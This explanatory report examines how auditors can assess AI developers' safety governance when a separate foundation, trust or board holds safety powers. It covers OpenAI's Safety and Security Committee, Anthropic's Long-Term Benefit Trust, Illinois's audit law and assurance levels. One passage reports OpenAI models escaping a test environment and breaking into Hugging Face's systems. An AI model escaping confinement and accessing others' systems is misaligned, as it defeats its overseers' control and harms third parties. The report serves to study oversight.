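# Auditing AI Developers' Safety Governance When a Foundation, Trust or Separate Board Holds It

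## Safety powers held outside the developer, and what it means to audit them

Several companies that build advanced AI models have promised to hold back any model that proves too dangerous. Two of the largest have given a legally separate organisation part of the power to enforce that promise. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sits under a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, whose board has a committee that can stop a release. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has an independent trust that elects most of its directors. The reasoning in both cases is much the same, that people who stand to profit from a release may judge its safety too leniently, so someone with other duties should have a say.

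A safety power held outside the developer is hard to audit. Suppose a company's safety policy says a separate committee can halt an unsafe release, and the company hires an auditor to examine its safety governance. The auditor can read the company's emails, interview its engineers and go through its release records. But the committee belongs to another organisation, with its own files and lawyers. It has no contract with the auditor and no obligation to share its minutes. The auditor may end up giving an opinion on the company's safeguards without having seen how the committee, the final safeguard, works.

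The developer is the audited company that trains and deploys the models. An affiliated body is a legally separate foundation, trust or board that holds safety powers over the developer. The main auditor gives the overall conclusion on the developer and has to decide how to handle the affiliated body.

### What an auditor does

In an audit, someone independent gathers evidence (documents, interviews, records of what happened) and reports in writing whether the facts meet a stated set of requirements, called criteria. Without criteria, two people can agree on every fact about a committee and still disagree about whether it is "strong", because neither has said what "strong" means.

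Assurance is the degree of confidence that the auditor intends the conclusion to give readers. Financial auditors offer two levels, reasonable and limited. Reasonable assurance is high but short of certainty, and it takes extensive testing. Limited assurance is lower and rests mostly on questions and comparisons, so the auditor reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statements were wrong.

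Most governance audits deal with controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or catch a particular failure. For example, a company might require a safety committee to approve each model in writing before release. The auditor first checks the rule's design, meaning whether it would stop an unsafe release if everyone followed it. It would not if a senior manager could waive it, or if the committee could give its approval after the launch. The auditor then checks operating effectiveness, meaning whether the rule worked over a period. If the company released twelve models during the year, the auditor compares each launch date in the release log with the date of the committee's approval. If eleven approvals came before the launch and one came two days after it, the rule did not operate throughout the year, even though it was well designed.

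When the committee that approves releases belongs to another organisation, the company still has the release log and the letters of approval it received. The other organisation holds the records of what the committee read before approving a model, how long it deliberated and whether anyone objected. An auditor who sees only the company's records therefore can't tell whether the committee spent a week reviewing each model or approved them all without scrutiny.

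### OpenAI: a committee that can halt a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and launched a commercial subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' returns. The new company would have run all the operations, while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in health care, education and science. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, secured 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. A memorandum with California and a parallel statement from Delaware (together, the restructuring agreements) record these concessions. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025.

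Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) examines the terms and quotes both documents at length. It comes from advocates who had opposed the original plan, so its judgements should be read with that in mind, though the wording it quotes does not depend on their opinions.

The foundation alone appoints the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, through a special class of stock called Class N (Not For Private Gain, 2026). It can also remove directors, as can a two-thirds vote of the stockholders. The other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Without that limit, they could remove each director they thought too attached to the mission as soon as the foundation appointed one. The foundation's own stake, 26% of the common equity at the restructuring, also makes it harder for investors to remove directors. If votes are proportional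 to equity, investors would need about nine tenths of the shares the foundation doesn't hold to reach two thirds without its support.

OpenAI's directors may balance the mission against money on most questions, but on safety and security they must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That duty falls on the company's own board, so an auditor of the developer can test it. Board papers would show whether the directors had considered revenue when discussing a risky launch. It is harder to determine which questions the duty covers, because the agreements define "safety and security issues" to include everything that the members of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee do and decide. The scope of the directors' duty therefore depends partly on the foundation committee's work.

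The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and has an approval right over them. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power is probably the most valuable clause in the agreements for the public, but it makes an auditor's job harder. An auditor can check a model's test results against a threshold. Deciding whether to go beyond the thresholds takes judgement, and there are no published criteria for outsiders to assess when the committee should have halted a release.

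The full extent of the committee's powers is not public either. The agreements describe them as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", so an auditor would have to find out how the committee worked before October 2025. In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain referred to an unpublished September 2024 document that apparently defines the scope of the powers. A year later, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the foundation board's Unanimous Written Consent on the committee's authority (probably the same document), along with the contract language behind the approval right. An auditor of the developer has a fair chance of seeing the contract, because the company should have a copy, but the consent belongs to the foundation, which may withhold it.

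The chair of the SSC must be a foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter holds the post. Under the California memorandum, the chair may attend the company board's meetings as an observer. The company must also give the foundation the resources and staff it reasonably needs for its mission, and access to the company's research, intellectual property, models and employees. These rights give the company's auditor no access to the foundation. But somebody at OpenAI knows which questions the committee sent, when they arrived and what the company sent back, and an auditor can ask that person.

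For most of the first year, Kolter was the only foundation director who was not also a director of the company. This overlap weakens the foundation's appointment power a good deal, because the people who can dismiss the company's directors are largely those directors themselves. Fortune (2026) reported the view of a scholar, Fried, that OpenAI's guardians are under no more constraint than the directors of 2023, who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Fried conceded that the present board was unlikely to do anything drastic in the near term. The overlap makes it easier for an auditor to interview people who know the foundation's business, but a director with two roles can answer one question for the company and decline the next on behalf of the foundation.

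To limit this, the agreements require directors with two roles to take annual training on what they owe to each organisation. They also gave the foundation a year from the restructuring to have a second director who was not also on the company's board. In September 2026, about a month before that deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC, and that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stand aside from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Both his former job at OpenAI and his current government role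 are relevant to assessing the committee's independence. His appointment gives the SSC a second member with no vote on the company's board and, just as usefully, one who has spent years on the technical problems.

A director can be independent of the company's board and still care about the company's share price. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it also holds a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the SSC when it considers a release. This argument is based on incentives, and testing it against an actual decision would require the committee's own papers.

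The agreements provide some protection against later changes. OpenAI must give the Attorneys General 21 days' notice before any transaction that narrows the foundation's rights over the company, and senior executives must be available to meet their offices at least quarterly. Whether OpenAI has kept to the agreements so far is disputed. The foundation's power over board seats comes from its stock, while the SSC's approval right comes from a contract, so an auditor cannot confirm both from one document. The difference could matter soon because OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or earlier. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that both sets of rights would survive.

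### Anthropic: a trust that chooses directors

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, as an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who worked on the trust's legal design for the company, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The LTBT is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, unlike an ordinary trust, which serves particular beneficiaries. Its trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly. The company chose the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano. The serving trustees choose later ones for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

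Anthropic disclosed far more of the structure when it decided to sell shares to the public, because a US company that does so must first describe its governance to investors. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement of 26 October, calls the structure "novel" on its cover. The trust holds the only share of Class T stock, which generally lets it elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorised seats on the board. The share carries no general vote on other matters and no claim on profits. Trading in the company's ordinary Class A shares began on 19 November, according to the investors' guide *Anthropic IPO*, so the trust now holds these powers over a listed company.

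Before the listing the board had seven seats. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who filled them in early October:

- The common stockholders elected two directors, the chief executive Dario Amodei and the president Daniela Amodei.
- The holders of voting preferred stock, who are investors, elected Yasmin Razavi.
- The trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had a fourth seat to fill.

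Once Anthropic is listed, a general stockholder vote fills every board seat that the trust does not control. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, however many ordinary shares the company issues, and the Class A holders together have the other 49.9%. Founder LLC, a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders, holds the Class F share. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. If they cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the proportions in which the Class A holders voted. The trust and the founders therefore choose the whole board between them.

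The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven drafts of the filing that Anthropic has made public and found no founder share in the first. Control there lay with the trust. The share has no expiry date, though it will lapse eventually, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. (The share letters invite confusion. OpenAI's Class N carries the foundation's power over the board. Anthropic's Class N has no general vote and belongs mainly to business partners such as Google and Amazon.)

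The trust's majority of seats and the founders' majority of votes can't be added together, because they are majorities of different things. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point and traces the chain of command. The trust picks most directors, the directors oversee the executives, and the executives and their staff decide how to train and release Claude. Anthropic expressly states in the filing that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive. In 2023, a spokesperson told TheWrap, in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove him or any other employee. A board majority elected by the trust could presumably do so.

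The trust's majority is also weaker in practice than on paper. Jay Kreps, a trust-appointed director, left in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders. According to loops, the chief executive breaks a tie on the board. So for at least four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others, even if united, if the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sided against them. An auditor who checked only that the trust had a majority of the authorised seats would have missed this.

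Careful outsiders have struggled to work out even which board seats belong to the trust. Kingston, a business ethics professor who pieced the board together from announcements before the filing, concluded that Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei as a trust appointee, but loops lists her as the common stockholders' choice. Writing about the filing itself, thezvi calls one of the Class T seats "trickier" than the rest. Whether the trust has a majority depends on a single seat, so an auditor would want to see the signed resolution electing each director, which should be in the developer's corporate records.

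Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* described in its report on the filing. Its name resembles that of OpenAI's SSC, but it belongs to the developer, so an auditor of the developer can routinely ask for its minutes. An auditor has no comparable access to the trustees. The trustees themselves, under an agreement with Anthropic, can request any information or resources from the company reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for instance to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. As at OpenAI, the information flows from the company to the body above it. The company would have a record of requests and refusals.

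Anthropic says in the filing that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its public benefit purpose. OpenAI's directors must disregard stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. If minutes of a board discussion about safety recorded a director arguing for a launch because a delay would cost a billion dollars, they would be evidence of a breach at OpenAI, but at Anthropic they would show the director considering one of the interests the board must balance.

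### Could the stockholders overrule the trust?

The sharpest dispute about the trust has been over whether it has any power that others cannot take away. It began in 2023, when Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities of the stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained board seats. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees could also agree on changes with the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, with the directors. Morley and colleagues defended the failsafe as a protection for stockholders in an arrangement that nobody had tried before.

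Critics thought the failsafe might leave the trust with no real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the best-known statement of this criticism, published on the site AI Lab Watch in 2024, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. It added that Anthropic had not published the details needed to judge how easily they could do so, including the size of the supermajority required and who held enough shares to reach it. If a few large investors could reach it, the trustees could act only as long as those investors did not object. Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked.

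The failsafe could have this effect without being used. Trustees who know they will lose their powers if they make a certain decision may decide differently, and no record would show it. But, as the lawyers and the company both argued, it would have been strange to make a first attempt at such a trust impossible to correct. Whether the failsafe was reasonable therefore depended on how many votes it required and who could cast them.

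Some of the missing terms were available to anyone who asked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is based on copies of the certificate and its earlier versions that its writer requested from the State of Delaware. One clause depends on the date on which the board determines that the company has raised $6 billion in total. Anthropic had reportedly raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, but public fundraising figures cannot show whether the board has made that determination. A board resolution can, and an auditor of the developer can get that kind of document even though a blogger cannot.

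By October 2026 the certificate had changed, and loops found nothing in it that let other stockholders override the trust. The Class T share could be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. Any way to dismantle the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at that time. Before asking the trustees for a copy, an auditor would look in the exhibits that normally accompany a registration statement.

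The filing of 26 October confirms that an override exists and makes it clearer who holds it. On thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders vote through a separate class of stock, Class E, which counts only on certain limited matters. Their votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Outside investors can no longer reach a majority without the founders, let alone a supermajority, in any vote that counts all the stock together. There is therefore much less reason for the fear, raised in 2024, that they might override the trust for the sake of profit.

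A different weakness has replaced it. The trust exists partly to oversee the people who run the company, but the founders, who include the chief executive and the president, now hold one of the two approvals needed to overrule it. Anthropic told investors that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they may be. The other approval, the employees' vote, is a real safeguard, since staff who have pledged their shares to charity have less to gain personally from a higher price. But managers can still lift the trust's check with the help of their own staff, so an auditor should describe it as weaker than one they cannot lift.

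### What each body could do about one release

Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic each plan to launch a model on Friday, and that on Monday somebody finds a serious danger in it. OpenAI's SSC can ask for the test results, require a safeguard or halt the release. Anthropic's trustees have no vote on the launch, but they can ask for information and give advice. If the directors will not listen, the trustees can remove Class T directors and elect others, and the new majority could then instruct the chief executive or replace him. This is a serious power that may keep directors attentive even if it is never used, but using it takes several steps and willing replacements, and might not be finished by Friday. The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business, but the published descriptions don't suggest that a model launch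 is one of them.

But the trust's power is broader than the SSC's, because whoever picks a company's directors has some influence over everything the board decides, including budgets, lobbying and who runs the company. The SSC has authority only over "safety and security", and it is unclear where that ends. OpenAI's foundation also has the slower power of appointing directors, but nearly all of the foundation's own directors sit on the board they appoint.

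What the trustees know affects whom they choose. In 2026 Kingston counted three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity, Richard Fontaine and the economist Ben Bernanke. He thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the danger of losing control of an AI system less well. thezvi had a similar impression from the filing, that the body was better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. Both comments concern whether the trustees would recognise when to use the trust's legal powers, rather than the powers themselves.

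An auditor would test the two bodies differently. OpenAI releases models often, so the auditor could sample a series of decisions, and Kolter has testified that the SSC formally asked for delays twice. The trust has acted rarely. An auditor could check every election of a director since 2023 in an afternoon, mostly from the company's records, but would still not know why the trustees chose those people or what the trustees would do in a crisis. If trustees have never removed a director, they may be content with the board, or they may not be paying attention. Only their papers and interviews with them could help an auditor tell which.

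In both cases, the text that grants a power tends to be easier to get than the text that limits it or explains how to use it.

| Power | Who holds it | Governing document | Is the document public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require safeguards or halt an OpenAI release | SSC of the OpenAI Foundation | Restructuring agreements; a contract with the company; the foundation board's written consent on the SSC's scope | Agreements yes; contract and consent no |
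| Appoint OpenAI's directors | OpenAI Foundation alone | Restructuring agreements; terms of the Class N stock in the company's certificate of incorporation | Yes |
| Remove OpenAI's directors | OpenAI Foundation; also two thirds of the stockholders, within a yearly limit | Restructuring agreements; certificate of incorporation | Yes |
| Obtain information and staff from OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Restructuring agreements | Yes, in general terms |
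| Elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors | LTBT, through the Class T share | Anthropic's certificate of incorporation; summary in the prospectus | Yes |
| Elect Anthropic's other directors | All voting stockholders, with 50.1% of the vote in Founder LLC's hands | Certificate of incorporation; summary in the prospectus | Yes |
| Choose the trustees | The trustees then serving, after consulting the company | Trust agreement | Not as of early October 2026; lawyers' summary only |
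| Obtain information from Anthropic | The trustees, with some exceptions | Agreement between the trust and the company | Lawyers' summary only |
| Overrule or change the LTBT without its consent | Founders together with employees, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus | Trust agreement and related documents | In part, through the prospectus |

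## Whether an audit of the developer covers the body above it

An auditor hired by OpenAI or Anthropic cannot decide on its own to include the foundation or the trust. The audit's scope depends on who has to undergo it, which criteria the auditor applies and whose records the auditor can demand. These may not all cover the same bodies. For example, the criteria can include a foundation committee's approval of each release while the auditor has a right to see only the developer's files.

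Developers and outside assessors have mostly settled these points by private contract. Illinois has now written them into a statute, which shows where the boundary falls when nobody has negotiated it.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

SB 315, which the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This requirement takes it significantly further than the earlier laws in California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require such audits.

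Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to a developer that trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, such a developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

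The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with this section of the Act, and describe and explain any material deviations. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

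Many of the audit criteria come from the developer's own framework, because the developer must comply with it. The Act lists ten topics the framework must address, including how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the framework. None of the topics concerns a parent organisation, and the developer has a good deal of freedom over what to write about each one.

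Under the access clause, the auditor "shall be granted access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the clause does not specify who must grant it. Read broadly, "all materials" would include a foundation's minutes if the auditor needed them. The surrounding text supports a narrower reading, in which the developer hands over what it holds. The only materials the clause mentions specifically are unredacted versions of documents published under the Act. The developer may also impose security rules, such as making the auditor read papers on its premises, to protect its trade secrets, among other things.

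The penalties also fit the narrower reading. The Illinois General Assembly set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's Attorney General can seek these fines from a large developer that fails to have an audit or breaches its own framework, but not from a foundation that withholds its minutes.

The access clause might still help in practice. If the developer can't supply necessary materials, its audit may not satisfy the Act, and the developer would be the one in violation. So it has a reason to get the foundation's consent in advance, perhaps in the same contract that gives the committee its powers. The auditor must also describe the nature of the information reviewed, so a careful reader of the published report should be able to tell if the committee's papers were missing, unless the developer has redacted that passage.

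### Affiliates matter for revenue, not for access

Under the Act, an affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. "Person" includes corporations, trusts and committees. The OpenAI Foundation is almost certainly an affiliate of OpenAI, because it alone appoints the company's directors. Anthropic's trust is probably an affiliate of Anthropic, because it elects a majority of the board, but the Act does not define control and the founders' votes complicate the question.

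The only consequence of being an affiliate is that the affiliate's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. This presumably stops a developer from staying under the threshold by dividing its business among several companies. The word "affiliate" does not appear in the provisions on the framework, the audit, access or penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic exceed the threshold on their own revenue, so counting their affiliates' revenue makes no difference to them.

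A regulator could also argue that a company and its foundation together count as one developer, because the Act's definition of "person" extends to a "group of persons acting in concert". But the Act defines a developer as whoever trains a model or initiates the training, and a committee whose main power is to stop releases would be hard to fit into that definition.

The narrow use of "affiliate" also affects the auditor's independence. The Act bars an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, but it has no equivalent rule for the affiliated body. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away at least $1 billion in a year, partly for work on making society resilient to AI, according to Not For Private Gain. A safety nonprofit could apparently depend on the foundation's grants and audit OpenAI without breaking this rule. The nonprofit would have to explain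 in its report how it manages conflicts of interest, and readers would want to know about the grants.

One other provision of the Act mentions parents. From 2027, large developers must file a statement listing their owners. If the developer or its "ultimate parent" is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5%, so it would include the OpenAI Foundation if the foundation's stake is still near the original 26%. For a publicly traded company, the cut-off is 50%. Anthropic's trust would probably not be listed, because the provision covers only owners and the trust's influence doesn't come from ownership.

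### Other laws, and two bills about auditors

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups them with parts of the European Union's AI Act as rules under which developers generally assess their own risks and publish the results. Developers can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking their own frameworks, but the law does not require an annual independent audit to find such breaches. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found that Illinois closely followed the other two states' definitions and thresholds. If California or New York only added an audit duty, it would probably not cover the affiliated body there either.

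The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing and managing systemic risks, meaning severe risks from the most capable models. For EU purposes, OpenAI has assigned the oversight to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company that provides its models in Europe. Someone checking whether OpenAI had assigned this responsibility would start with the Irish board, which is well below the foundation in the corporate structure.

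Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify developers that applied. Such rules may make auditors more competent or more honest, but neither bill, in its 2025 form, required developers to undergo an audit or gave auditors a right to see a foundation's papers.

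### When the framework mentions the committee

Suppose a developer's published framework bars the sale of any model in the highest risk tier until the foundation's safety committee has approved it in writing. The company launches such a model on 10 March 2028, but the committee's approval letter is dated 12 March. Under the Illinois Act, the company has departed from its framework. If the departure is material, the auditor must report it, along with the company's explanation.

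The auditor can establish all this from the company's own files, which would also show what the company told the committee. If engineers recorded that the model had helped testers plan a cyberattack in nine out of ten trials, but the committee's briefing mentioned only "some residual cyber risk", that would be a more serious finding than a letter two days late. The auditor still wouldn't know how the committee discussed the briefing unless the foundation agreed to show its papers.

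If the rule were not in the framework, the same launch on the same dates would not breach the framework. The company might still have broken its contract with the foundation, or a promise to a state attorney general, but the auditor could report substantial compliance with the Illinois Act. The committee would have the same powers, but none of the audit's criteria would involve them.

This gives developers a reason to leave an outside check out of their frameworks, since a company that describes the check precisely can be fined for breaching its framework if it misses a step. The Act partly remedies this. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the audit covers compliance with the whole section. So if the company omits the committee from its framework but tells customers that independent experts approve every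 release, the auditor can test that claim. However, the Act excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, so executives who sincerely believed that the committee was reading its briefings would probably be safe even if it wasn't.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two documents that could supply the criteria, and they treat the foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) differently. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's own policy for deciding which models are too dangerous to develop or release. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its framework under California law and as a public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It would presumably serve for Illinois too. When announcing the newer document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including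 practices that go beyond legal requirements.

According to the introduction to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and "our Board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight of these decisions". An auditor would struggle to test "oversight", which could mean anything from a yearly briefing to a review of each launch. The wording also dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and OpenAI now has two boards.

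The Frontier Governance Framework mentions the SSC once, where OpenAI commits to present material updates to the framework to the committee and the Irish board "for oversight". OpenAI will also publish the changes, with reasons, within 30 days. An auditor could check this in an hour or so from the slides, the meeting invitation and the published list of changes. But the framework gives the committee no stated part in decisions about models, so OpenAI could release a model over the SSC's objection and still comply with it, although it would be defying a committee with a contractual right to stop the release.

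One sentence in the newer framework could change that result, because it refers the reader to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which covers decision-making, for "additional detail" on how OpenAI governs deployment. If the appendix counts as part of the framework, the auditor has to test whatever role it gives the SSC. OpenAI could reply that a pointer to further reading isn't a commitment, and that it kept the two documents separate because one contains practices the law does not require. But the Illinois Act requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model. If the details of who decides are only in the appendix, there is a fair case for treating it as part of what OpenAI promised. The auditor and OpenAI would do well to settle this in writing before testing starts.

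Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one. A comparison of the two supports much of the criticism:

- The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halt further development of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The newer framework describes nearly the same capabilities in biology and cyberattacks as its third tier, but it restricts deployment and has no equivalent commitment to halt development.
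- In the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm. In the newer one, it makes recommendations and may propose updates.
- The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with high cyber capabilities. The newer one applies to models used only inside the company "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight.
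- OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts under the newer framework, so it could ask nobody and remain in compliance.

But the newer framework is broader in some respects. It defines severe harm as starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, though OpenAI describes its work on that as exploratory. Still, the commitments that most restrict OpenAI are mainly in the Preparedness Framework, which is less likely to be legally enforceable.

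Not For Private Gain also objects that the Preparedness Framework omits the SSC's power to halt releases. An auditor should check this claim against Appendix B before repeating it. OpenAI may have replaced the text before the first Illinois audit, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

The incident in that title shows how much the choice of document affects an audit. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Confinement had failed before, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about those earlier failures. The newer framework contains procedures for detecting, investigating and reporting safety incidents. An auditor could test each of them, but none requires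 OpenAI to inform the SSC. The auditor could therefore find that staff had followed the incident plan without checking whether the SSC, which has the power to intervene, knew about the incident.

The auditor's client may also depend on which company signs up to the framework. The entity responsible for complying with the California law is OpenAI OpCo LLC, an operating company in the group. If OpenAI makes the same company responsible in Illinois, there may be two organisations above the auditor's client, the foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, whose directors have a duty to put the mission before profit in safety decisions. The engagement terms should give the auditor access to both OpCo and the PBC, because the PBC's board papers are too important for access to depend on goodwill.

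### Asking upwards

The auditor of a corporate group usually starts with the parent company, which hires the auditor and controls the subsidiaries. If a subsidiary is slow to open its books, the parent can order it to. Financial auditors' rules for group audits largely assume that the audit moves from parent to subsidiary in this way.

An auditor hired by OpenAI or Anthropic has to work in the other direction, from the company up to the body that oversees it. The foundation or the trustees can dismiss the client's directors, and the client can ask them for their papers but cannot order them to cooperate. A chief executive may be reluctant to press the people who oversee the company for evidence that they are overseeing it properly. The auditor's usual threat, to report that management withheld evidence, is also much weaker when management doesn't have the evidence.

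The affiliated body could solve much of this by joining the engagement. The foundation already has rights to information from OpenAI, so an auditor working for both organisations could compare what the company sent with what the committee received and did. The Illinois Act requires the developer to retain the auditor, but it doesn't stop a foundation from signing the same engagement letter and giving the auditor access to its files. The foundation would have a conflict of interest in helping to choose who audits its own committee, but developers have the same conflict whenever they hire an auditor.

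An auditor with access might also find little to examine. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the SSC consists of part-time board members. If the committee relies on the company's employees to prepare its papers, most of the record may already be in the company's files. That would make the evidence easier to obtain, but it would also give the auditor more reason to doubt the committee's independence.

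### Audits of the whole organisation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a correct finding about one part can still mislead. The paper calls this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might find strong safeguards on a public chatbot while the company runs a more capable model with fewer restrictions internally.

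The same reasoning applies to affiliated bodies, but Brundage and colleagues use "developer" and "company" interchangeably, and their account of organisation-level audits has no rule for a separate parent that holds safety powers. They list boards among the recipients of the full, unredacted audit report.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The table lists each level with their rough estimate of its cost. The last column is an inference from the access at each level, since the level descriptions do not mention affiliated bodies.

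| Level | Time and estimated cost | Evidence about governance | What it would reveal about a foundation's committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks; $300,000–$600,000 | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | The company's own account of the committee |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Records of decisions, escalation logs, interviews across departments | Approval letters and the company's briefings to the committee |
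| AAL-3, high | Several years of continuous work; several million dollars a year | Authority to examine any system, process or decision, and continuous access to internal communications about safety | The company's dealings with the committee as they happen |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that assume active deception; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | The same, with better protection against forged or missing company records |

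Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-2 would be a large improvement here. In their example of a conclusion at that level, the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is what a reader would want to know about the SSC's approvals. Higher levels give the auditor more access to the company, but even at AAL-4 the foundation's minutes belong to a different organization.

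Under the AAL descriptions, a lead auditor is expected to bring in specialist subcontractors, and at AAL-2 the lead auditor coordinates them and takes responsibility for the result. This would work for a cybersecurity firm the lead auditor had chosen, but not for an auditor the foundation had hired separately and the lead auditor could not supervise. The descriptions give no rule for relying on that auditor's report, although financial auditing has detailed standards for this.

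Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company withholds access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning it should assume that the evidence would have been unfavourable. It is less clear what the auditor should do when the company cooperates but its foundation refuses. Marking the company down would punish it for having an overseer it can't control, and might discourage other developers from setting one up. Ignoring the refusal would let the company take credit for a safeguard that nobody had checked.

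A sensible auditor would give the company no credit for the committee's work without evidence of it, and would check how hard the company had tried to get that evidence. One email to the foundation's lawyers would not be enough, particularly at OpenAI, where most of the directors who could authorise the request also sit on the board that would answer it.

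## How financial auditors rely on another auditor's report

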